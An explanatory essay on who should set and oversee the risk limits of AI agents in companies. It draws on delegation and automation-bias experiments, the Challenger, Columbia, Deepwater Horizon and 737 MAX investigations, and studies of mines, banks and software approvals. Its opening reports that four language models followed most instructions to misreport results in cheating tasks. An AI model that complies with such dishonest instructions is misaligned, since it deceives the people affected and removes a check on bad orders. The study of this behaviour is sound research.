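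The human and AI agents differed much more. Across the two tasks, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting in that specific task, added to the end of the user's instructions. More general reminders about honesty worked less well.

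Developers have since replaced these models, and the compliance rates may not hold for current ones. But the human refusals suggest that companies can lose a safeguard when they automate. A clerk who thinks a refund policy is reckless may object or quietly ignore it. If an agent applies the policy instead, a bad decision by the sponsor is less likely to meet resistance before it affects customers.

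Buying an agent may raise a similar problem. In a supplementary study, participants chose agents based on their past reports and preferred the dishonest ones. They were also more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Misjudging how the agent will choose

A sponsor with no selfish motive can also set a threshold too high by misjudging the agent. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people in the United States to make nine decisions about gambles, delayed payments, sharing money and strategic games. The participants then predicted the average choice GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would make for a human user in the same situations. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the model's average.

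| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. GPT-4o was more cautious than people in one gamble and less cautious in the other, so a simple rule such as "AI is more careful" would not have corrected the predictions.

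Participants also expected the model to share their tastes. Those who bet ten tokens more than average in the first gamble predicted, on average, that the model would bet almost four tokens more. Heavy users of AI were no more accurate than others. When He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices, these participants projected their own tastes about as much, but their average predictions were much closer to the truth.

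Nobody in this experiment handed a decision to an AI system. The effects on delegation come from a model by He and colleagues in which the loss grows with the square of the gap between the AI's choice and the user's ideal. If people expect the AI to share 40% of what is distinctive about their preferences, roughly the middle of the experimental estimates, they perceive only 36% of the loss that those preferences cause when they delegate. They therefore delegate too often. In the model, a better AI can leave its users worse off, because they respond to the improvement by delegating far too much.

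People can make this mistake whether or not they bear the loss. A cautious fraud analyst would tend to expect the agent to be cautious, a bold sponsor would tend to expect it to be bold, and both would feel more comfortable than they should. Giving the decision to someone who bears the risk doesn't correct that, but comparing the agent's proposals with staff decisions might.

The gap between people's predictions and models' answers may be smaller for newer models than it was for GPT-4o. He et al. expect people's tendency to project their own tastes onto models to last longer, since people with different preferences will still make different predictions about the same answer.

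Neither they nor Köbis and colleagues had managers choose an agent's limits while coworkers bore the losses from its errors. Applying their results to a company therefore means combining separate findings about incentives, instructions and expectations.

### Making people answer for the result

Many companies try to solve the problem by making someone accountable for the agent. Most of the relevant experiments concern *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them, so they apply more directly to the supervisor who approves an agent's actions than to the sponsor who sets its threshold.

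The bias can be large even when people know that the system makes mistakes. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes a flight simulation with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid. On six of 100 events, the aid failed to alert students to something their instruments showed. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while those without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

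They did this although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. They even underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so low trust in a system evidently does not guarantee that people will check it. The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

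Professional experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

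In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), automation bias decreased when participants had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, according to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023). *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later test in which 52 students had to tell friend from enemy in simulated combat. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

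Other results are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried the treatment on pilots trained to fly with computerized cockpits and found no significant effect. The pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In a hiring simulation, Kupfer and colleagues told some participants that they were responsible for the decision and others that the AI system could make errors. Only the warning about errors led to more checking.

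Making someone "responsible" for an agent in a job description may therefore achieve little. Adding a second approver may not help much either. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Specific information about how the agent fails looks more promising, and the people who bear the risk often have it.

The kind of accountability also matters. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, contrasts scrutiny of the process a person uses with scrutiny of the outcome alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held people accountable for outcomes. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 participants managed resources with an AI agent, and 20 of them expected to justify their decision strategy, a form of process accountability. Those 20 took more time and shared more with the agent than the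 others did. This suggests that they were more engaged, but it doesn't show that they would catch more of the agent's mistakes.

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) appears to describe the same experiment. The participants who didn't expect an interview were told that nobody was collecting data, so the two groups may have differed in how seriously they took the task as well as in accountability. These experiments don't directly compare the two kinds of accountability, and the choice between them must depend partly on how agents fail.

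When failures are rare, outcomes are weak evidence of how careful someone was. Suppose a supervisor approves 200 login resets without reading them, and 0.2% of such requests come from thieves. The batch has a 67% chance of containing no thief's request, in which case the supervisor's results look as good as a careful colleague's. A reviewer could tell the two apart by asking what each one checked.

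Wilkins also cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know their audience. A sponsor who reports only to an executive known to want savings can prepare a justification based on savings. That justification won't be enough if the sponsor also has to explain the threshold to the fraud desk before it takes effect.

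### A field trial of safety committees

None of these laboratory experiments changed who had a say in a real organization. The closest field experiment is *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), for which the economist Laura Boudreau worked with multinational clothing companies and 84 of their supplier factories in Bangladesh. Bangladeshi law already required safety committees of managers and workers. The multinationals enforced this requirement in a randomly selected group of the factories, and Boudreau compared these with the rest.

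Enforcement increased compliance with the law and improved safety indicators. Boudreau found no sign that it made the factories less productive, which is some evidence that giving the people who bear the risk a voice need not slow the business down. The improvements came from factories that already had better management practices. Badly managed factories did not become safer, and their workers' job satisfaction fell.

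The workers on these committees bore the risk themselves, since they would be inside the building during a fire. But the trial compared stronger committees with weaker ones, and managers kept the final decision about safety. The factories also faced pressure from customers whose business they needed. A retailer that creates a committee for its own AI agents may see a smaller effect if nobody outside the company insists that the committee meet.

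Factory hazards, such as a locked exit, are also easier to notice than an agent's mistakes. A returns clerk may work beside an agent for weeks without realizing that it has been refunding the wrong customers.

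## What accident investigations found about who held the decision

Official accident investigations reconstruct decisions from memos and sworn testimony, so unlike laboratory experiments, they can show what people do under a real deadline when colleagues are objecting. Four disasters are especially well documented: the losses of the space shuttles Challenger (1986) and Columbia (2003), the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig (2010), and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019).

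| Disaster | Who could set or waive the safety limit | Pressure on them | Who bore the harm | Who objected but couldn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | NASA's booster manager and the officials above him | A growing launch schedule and promises to customers | Seven astronauts | Engineers at the company that built the boosters |
| Columbia | Managers of the shuttle program | Budget cuts and a deadline for the space station | Seven astronauts | Engineers who wanted photographs of the wing |
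| Deepwater Horizon | BP's engineers on shore and its supervisors on the rig | A well almost six weeks late and over budget | Eleven workers, none of them BP staff, and the Gulf coast | A contractor's engineer and a rig supervisor |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, partly through employees who acted for the regulator | Competition with Airbus | 346 passengers and crew | Boeing engineers and a factory manager |

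### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The second ring was a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. On January 28, 1986, a joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

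The Rogers Commission, which investigated the space shuttle Challenger accident, traced the problem back to 1977, when a pressure test showed that the booster joint opened instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. A memo he drafted the next year warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure, but NASA kept the design.

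On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. Managers didn't report this at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, which meant that one failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, but headquarters waived that requirement in March 1983, days before a launch. Two officials said the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied it.

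After two joints were damaged in February 1984, managers set a limit on how much damage they would accept. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Based on this margin of about 5%, the managers decided that the problem need not delay launches.

A change to a safety test then made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joints to check for leaks, and NASA raised the pressure to make the check more reliable. Both NASA and Thiokol knew that the air could also blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. The main joints had shown one problem in the first nine flights, but after the change they showed damage or leakage on more than half.

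On a shuttle flight in April 1985, a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it himself for six flights in a row. He reasoned that an earlier, weaker leak check had missed a faulty ring. The two most senior officials in the launch decision didn't know about the constraint.

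That December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Presidential Commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later called that listing an error.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People notice an unexpected sign of danger, review it, find a reason to tolerate the danger, and go ahead. When nothing bad happens, they treat the success as evidence that the same damage, or slightly more, is acceptable, and the cycle repeats. Each step looks small because they compare it with the previous flight rather than with the original design, under which any damage was a failure.

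A run of successes is weak evidence that a rare failure won't happen. If a joint failed disastrously on one flight in 50, the shuttle would still have had a 62% chance of completing 24 flights without such a failure, the number it flew before the Challenger disaster. People who approve an AI agent's actions may similarly grow more tolerant of its errors after a run of harmless ones.

### The night before the launch

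NASA was planning 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, which the Presidential Commission thought it could not have achieved. Customers were waiting for their satellites, and this put "relentless pressure" (the investigation's phrase, quoted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*) on the people who also judged whether each flight was safe.

On January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. In the coldest earlier launch, the rings had been at 53°F, and hot gas had got past the primary ring in two main joints. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. Mulloy objected that this amounted to a new launch rule on the eve of launch and might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but he would not launch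 against it.

Thiokol therefore had a veto in practice, and its managers gave it up. They asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay. The senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. The Presidential Commission concluded that the managers reversed their position to accommodate "a major customer", which shows that a veto offers little protection when the person who holds it depends on the person who wants to go ahead.

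The burden of proof had also shifted. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening it tried and failed to prove that they weren't. Boisjoly had seen the soot from the cold launch but had no data to quantify the risk. A fraud desk would be in much the same position if it had to prove that a higher refund cap would cause losses.

Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager, at about 11:30 that night. They discussed whether ships could recover the boosters in bad weather, but Mulloy didn't mention the O-rings because he considered the matter settled at his own level. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the O-ring problem. The astronauts, who bore the risk, hadn't known about it either. John Young, who headed their office, called it "the secret seal, which no one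 that we know knew about".

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it had done so on most flights without disaster. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the program tolerated the problem without sufficient engineering justification. Engineers assessing the damage wanted the wing photographed in orbit, but managers canceled the request. The engineers had a vague mandate and little direct contact with the managers who ran the mission.

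NASA had already tried to make its safety staff independent. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency and no responsibility for its programs. NASA created an office at headquarters in 1986 but didn't give its head that authority. The General Accounting Office, which audited agencies for Congress, found in 1990 that safety offices at NASA's field centers still got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. A 1999 review again found that safety staff weren't independent enough. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the funding problem lasted until the accident.

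In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent safety function one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. The board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt preparations. Its own main proposal was an independent technical authority responsible for "technical requirements and all waivers to them" and for deciding what counted as an anomaly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for the program's costs or schedule.

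Challenger shows why the authority needed all of these powers. If it had controlled requirements but not waivers, a manager like Mulloy could still have suspended a limit flight by flight. Power over waivers alone would not have been enough either. Aldrich testified that the booster project didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly and so never filed the reports that would have alerted his office.

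A separately funded authority gains nothing from a launch but shares the blame for an accident. Like the fraud desk, it therefore has a reason to be too strict, so someone who answers for both safety and schedule must still be able to overrule it.

NASA put the authority under its chief engineer, who from 2005 delegated decisions about standards and waivers to selected senior engineers. In 2006, NASA moved much of this authority to the engineering organizations at its field centers, but kept their funding separate from the programs. The change brought the authority closer to the people with technical knowledge, but also to the projects they had to judge.

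The new arrangement was soon tested. Before a shuttle launch in July 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against flying because more foam might break off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. But unlike the senior officials in 1986, he knew about the objection and took responsibility for rejecting it.

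Reviewers also doubted that the authority would keep its influence. In *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005), Nancy Leveson and colleagues simulated its effects and found that a long run of successful flights could make people complacent and weaken the authority, causing risk to rise again.

### Deepwater Horizon

BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico with a rig leased from Transocean. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from the well and exploded. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that the well was almost six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget. It found that many of the decisions that had increased the risk of a blowout had also saved time, whether or not that was their purpose. One was BP's choice to use six centralizers, devices that keep a pipe in the middle of the well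 so that cement can surround it evenly. An engineer at Halliburton, the cement contractor, had recommended 21.

The original well design had to pass a formal risk review, but many later changes to the drilling procedures did not. The retailer in the refund example has the same weakness if finance must approve the first cap but a team leader can raise it on a settings page.

A last safeguard, a pressure test, depended on judgment because neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for interpreting it. On the day of the explosion, the crew lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas would push in. Each time they released the pressure in the drill pipe, it rose again, the last time to 1,400 pounds per square inch. This was a sign that the cement had failed. A Transocean supervisor thought something was wrong, but his shift ended. Other crew members attributed the pressure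 to a harmless cause, and BP's supervisors accepted their explanation.

The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, found in its investigation (2014–2016) that both companies focused far more on personal injuries, such as falls, than on warning signs of a major accident. Executives had visited the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. A company that judges its agent by the number of routine errors could similarly overlook a rare, very expensive failure.

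### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a new control system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was pointing too steeply upward. In both crashes, a faulty reading activated MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

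Boeing wanted to compete with Airbus's A320neo and to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if pilots needed simulator training. The committee also described objections from engineers and from Ed Pierson, a factory manager who asked for a halt to production in 2018 because exhausted staff were making mistakes. His superiors kept the line running. Pierson was concerned about assembly quality, not MCAS.

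The FAA could also have grounded the plane. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

In 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA at Congress's request reviewed Boeing's safety culture. To protect the employees who acted for the FAA from interference, Boeing had changed their reporting lines. The panel found that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and furlough rankings. As with NASA's safety offices, reorganization did not make the reviewers independent, because the people they reviewed could still affect their income.

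### What the investigations leave uncertain

The Rogers Commission blamed the Challenger accident mainly on poor communication and management at Marshall. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the center, this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, including those for accepting risks, and that their shared culture made each decision look reasonable. She disputes the common version of the Commission's interpretation, in which managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

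The testimony partly supports her. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions because tests suggested that the backup ring would seal early in the launch, and Thiokol's engineers had helped write the justifications for earlier flights. Giving them the final decision might well have prevented the Challenger launch, but probably not most of the launches that made damaged rings seem normal. Vaughan's account also implies that replacing the managers would have achieved little if their successors worked under the same rules and pressures.

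People who bear a risk sometimes accept it. Test pilots knowingly fly unproven aircraft. The rig crew on the Deepwater Horizon had more to lose than anyone at BP's offices, yet some of them explained away the failed pressure test. Their share of the loss in the threshold calculation was very large, but they greatly underestimated the probability of failure. Giving the decision to the people at risk helps only if they also have good information about the danger, which the astronauts did not.

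Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. On the night before Challenger's launch, someone pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the engineers' case that cold was the danger. The managers compared only flights with damaged rings, and these showed no obvious pattern. Data on the undamaged flights was available, but nobody had combined the two sets. When the Presidential Commission did, it found a striking pattern, with ring damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

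Investigators also choose their cases because something went wrong. They don't count the times managers rejected an objection and no accident followed, or the projects that succeeded under equally tight schedules. Their reports can therefore show how a warning fails to reach or persuade the person who decides, but not how much an independent authority reduces the accident rate. Measuring that would require comparing similar organizations with and without such an authority.

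### Applying the disasters to AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on Challenger, the 737 MAX and other disasters to argue that AI safety depends on organizations as much as on models. Their paper, *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy), criticizes companies that treat good benchmark results as proof that a whole system is safe, and safety reviews that have no veto.

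Boeing argued that MCAS's record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX, although the system worked differently in the tanker. A retailer would make a similar mistake if it cited its agent's good record on small refunds as a reason to let the agent reset customers' logins.

Kroll and colleagues also doubt that appointing an official critic is enough. They cite experiments on group discussion in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the person was only playing a part. A critic also needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. Even then, permission to object may change nothing unless the organization has agreed beforehand that certain objections will settle the matter. Thiokol's managers could still reopen the question even though their engineers could speak freely for hours.

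The paper synthesizes earlier research and case studies and does not test these measures in companies that use AI. Kroll and colleagues also warn against treating the measures as a ready-made cure. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they argue that a safety culture develops from how people work together and who has power over whom, and that a company can't install it like an operating system. That culture affects which precautions people regard as legitimate. A junior employee may feel entitled to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the organization is willing to accept a short-term loss. In the refund example, management would have to accept a two-day queue when the fraud desk lowers the agent's cap.

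## What studies of mines, banks and software teams show about shifting authority

Unlike accident investigations, studies of coal mines, banks and software teams also cover organizations where nothing went wrong. Researchers use them to compare organizations that divide authority over risk differently. But the organizations mostly chose their own arrangements, and whatever led them to that choice may also explain their record.

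### Miners who can shut a section

At many unionized American coal mines, a health and safety committee carries out its own inspections, accompanies government inspectors and trains miners. The union's contract with mine operators also lets the committee shut a hazardous section in extreme cases. Its members know the mine, and the people at risk from a roof fall are their colleagues.

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared injuries at 2,645 union and nonunion underground mines from 1993 to 2010. Her models adjusted for mine size, age, productivity, past injuries and penalties, location and mining method. For the same hours worked, union mines had about 65% fewer deaths (95% confidence interval 29% to 83%) and almost a quarter fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations (14% to 32%).

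But the union mines reported 35% more injuries of other kinds, including those from repetitive motion. Morantz thinks much of this comes from differences in reporting. Nonunion miners may keep quiet for fear of reprisals, and some unions may encourage exaggerated claims. She trusts the figures for deaths and traumatic injuries more because those are harder to hide. A company that gives its clerks a say over an AI agent may also see reported errors rise at first, even if the agent is no worse than before.

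The main threat to Morantz's conclusion is that union and nonunion mines may differ in ways the data don't capture. Most earlier researchers argued that dangerous mines are more likely to unionize, in which case the true benefit would be larger than her estimate. But operators who spend the least on safety may also be the best at keeping unions out, in which case she would be crediting unions with the effect of operators' own care. She also had no data on miners' age, experience or pay at each mine.

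Morantz also compared the same mines before and after they gained or lost a union, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between mines. Only 164 mines in her main data changed status. Deaths were still about 62% lower under a union, but the difference in traumatic injuries was small or absent, depending on the model. Morantz gives these results little weight because more than half of these mines went through a major disruption around the same time, such as a change of operator or a collapse in production.

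Even if unions make mines safer, the study can't separate the effect of the power to shut a section from the effects of everything else unions do. Government inspectors also spend more time at union mines. Morantz doubts that inspections explain the result, since the extra scrutiny is greatest at small mines and the safety benefit appears at large ones. Union status was associated with 30% fewer traumatic injuries in the largest quarter of mines, but there was no sign of a benefit in the smallest quarter, perhaps because a small workforce struggles to keep a committee active.

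The benefit also came late. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s mostly found none, and in Morantz's data the difference in traumatic injuries was small until about 1999, when it grew to roughly a third. She favors the explanation that the union needed years to train members who could use their rights. The committees had the power to shut sections by the 1980s at the latest, so that power alone evidently did not achieve much. Boudreau's trial in Bangladesh is consistent with this, since stronger safety committees helped only in the better-managed factories.

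### The right to stop work

*Stop-work authority* extends a committee's power to every worker, who may halt an operation they judge unsafe, without permission or penalty. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had this right on the day of the blowout, but nobody used it to halt work on the well after the pressure test. *Deep Water*, the National Commission's report, describes a survey taken a few weeks before the blowout in which 46% of the crew members questioned said some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

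Counting stoppages is a poor way to find out whether the right to stop work is effective. A rig with no stoppages in a year may be very safe, or its crew may be afraid to use the right. Workers also settle many problems by changing how they do a job, and nobody records that as a stoppage. Research therefore relies heavily on interviews and surveys. Weber and colleagues (2018) studied what helps and hinders workers who want to stop a job, and took their title from a common objection, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done."

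Related research measures *safety climate*, employees' shared view of how much priority their organization gives to safety. A meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues (2010) found that past injuries predicted an organization's climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Part of the correlation may therefore arise because accidents make people think badly of their employer. Among the elements of climate, perceived management commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

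These studies suggest why the same formal right might work at one company and fail at another, though they do not measure who holds the decision. A clerk who is allowed to switch off the refund agent will probably consider what happened to the last person who did so, and whether the two-day queue that followed counted against that person.

### Deference to expertise

In the 1980s, researchers began to study what they called high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend them on seeing a danger, and would not be punished for being wrong.

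In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Weick and Sutcliffe list *deference to expertise* as one of five principles of high-reliability organizations. When something unusual happens, the decision moves to whoever knows most about that problem, whatever their rank. In quiet periods, decisions follow the normal hierarchy.

The sailor on deck has the knowledge and also bears the risk, but in other cases one person has the knowledge and another bears the risk. The Challenger astronauts bore the risk, while the engineers in Utah understood the seals. In the login example, the engineer who runs the login system may know best how a thief could fool the agent, yet lose nothing if one does. The customer loses the most and knows nothing about the agent. Deferring to expertise would give the decision to the engineer, whereas deferring to whoever bears the harm would give it to the customer or the fraud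 desk.

Who counts as the expert also depends on the question. The vendor may know how often the model misreads a request, while the fraud staff know what new tactics thieves are trying. Early on, the expert may well be the sponsor, so a rule of deferring to expertise could let the person who gains most from a looser threshold set it. The principle was developed for crews who share a goal and have little to gain personally from taking a risk.

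Whereas accident investigations look only at failures, these researchers chose organizations with excellent records and described what they had in common, usually without a comparison group. Ordinary organizations may do the same things and still have accidents. Aircraft carrier crews also train constantly, at a cost few retailers would accept.

### Bank risk officers

A bank's chief risk officer oversees the risks that its lenders and traders take. Unlike a miner, the officer doesn't face physical danger, and when a loan fails, others bear most of the loss. Studies of banks therefore test whether a strong independent risk function helps, rather than whether the people who bear the harm should decide.

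Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large US bank holding companies. The index includes whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether that officer is among its best-paid executives, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee is. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better stock returns during it. They also had lower *tail risk*, a measure of how badly a bank's shares do on their worst days.

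From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year. The higher return matters because independent reviewers have a reason to be too strict, but these banks show no sign that caution reduced their profits. One possible reason is that a highly paid risk officer has a stake in the bank's success as well as its failures.

A cautious board might both hire a strong risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer would get credit for the board's caution. The opposite bias is also possible, since a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong officer to control them. An earlier version by Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), covering 2000 to 2008, compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in caution between banks. It also used a model that allows past risk to influence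 later controls. Stronger risk controls were still linked with lower risk under both methods.

Neither method accounts for a change in a bank's attitude to risk. If a board became more cautious in 2005, hired a powerful risk officer and sold its riskiest assets, the officer would appear to have caused the sale. Ellul (2015), in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, concludes that a strong risk function can restrain tail risk when it is compatible with the bank's business model and culture. Installing one in a bank whose leaders don't want it might therefore achieve less than the averages suggest.

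Whom the officer reports to may matter as well. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This finding fits NASA's reasons for separating its technical authority from the shuttle program. But a board that insists on hearing from its risk officer may also be more attentive in other ways, and the study covers only one crisis.

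### Pay that the company can take back

A bank can also leave the decision where it is and make the person who decides share the losses, most simply by paying executives in company shares. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found no evidence that banks performed better during the crisis when their chief executives' incentives were better aligned with shareholders' interests, and some evidence that they performed worse. Most of the chief executives had kept their shares and lost enormous sums.

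Either they misjudged the risk, as the Deepwater Horizon's crew did, or they correctly judged the risk to shareholders and ignored the losses to everyone else. Giving a sponsor balanced shares of an agent's savings and losses would not prevent either mistake.

Deferred pay, such as a pension, is money the bank still owes its executives. They can lose it if the bank fails, but it gives them little of the gain if a gamble succeeds. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found that banks whose chief executives held more deferred pay relative to shares had lower default risk and performed better in the crisis. Self-selection could again explain this result, because cautious people may prefer a pension to stock.

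*Clawbacks* let a company recover pay it has already awarded, for instance when it has to correct its accounts. Chan and colleagues (2012) found that companies that adopted them voluntarily later made fewer corrections. But in a second study (2015), they found that managers who stopped manipulating the accounts manipulated the business itself instead, for example by cutting research spending to meet an earnings target, and that the total amount of manipulation did not fall.

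The retailer will probably see something similar if it claws back the sponsor's bonus for every wrong refund the agent pays. The sponsor could avoid the penalty by making the agent refuse more customers, including some who are owed a refund.

### Outside approval of software changes

The best evidence against handing authority to outsiders comes from software. Many companies require a *change advisory board*, a committee of managers and specialists outside the team that wrote a software change, to approve it before it goes live. In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a survey of technology workers by a Google Cloud research program, respondents whose organizations required such a board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest performance group.

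Part of that result is almost automatic, because the performance groups depend partly on how quickly teams deliver software, and waiting for approval takes time. More importantly, DORA found no evidence that formal outside approval went with a lower share of failed changes. Forsgren, Humble and Kim had already reported in their book *Accelerate* (2018) that external approval went with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures but had no correlation with the failure rate. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the passage.

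One sentence in DORA's report makes this less clear, but it is probably a mistake. It says earlier research found a negative correlation between heavy approval processes and failure rates, which would literally mean that heavier approval went with fewer failures. But the next paragraph describes the lack of evidence for such a benefit as consistent with that same research.

According to DORA, slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. Its survey data supported this explanation. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also points out that people far from a change may not understand what it will do, so boards may catch fewer errors than their members suppose.

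The survey can't rule out reverse causation. DORA notes that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If troubled companies are the ones that set up boards, a board could prevent some failures and its company could still have no better a record than others. Respondents also rated their own organizations, and people who have to wait for a board's approval probably judge it less favorably than others would.

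A review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) avoids some of these problems because it used companies' records. It analyzed more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that the boards at some firms rejected no changes. The FCA questioned whether such boards worked as a control.

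A board that approves nearly everything can still be useful. Only 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, according to Pinsent Masons, so a perfect board would also have approved most of them. Teams may also fix or withdraw weak proposals because they know the board will review them. Judging the boards would require knowing whether the changes they rejected were the ones likely to fail.

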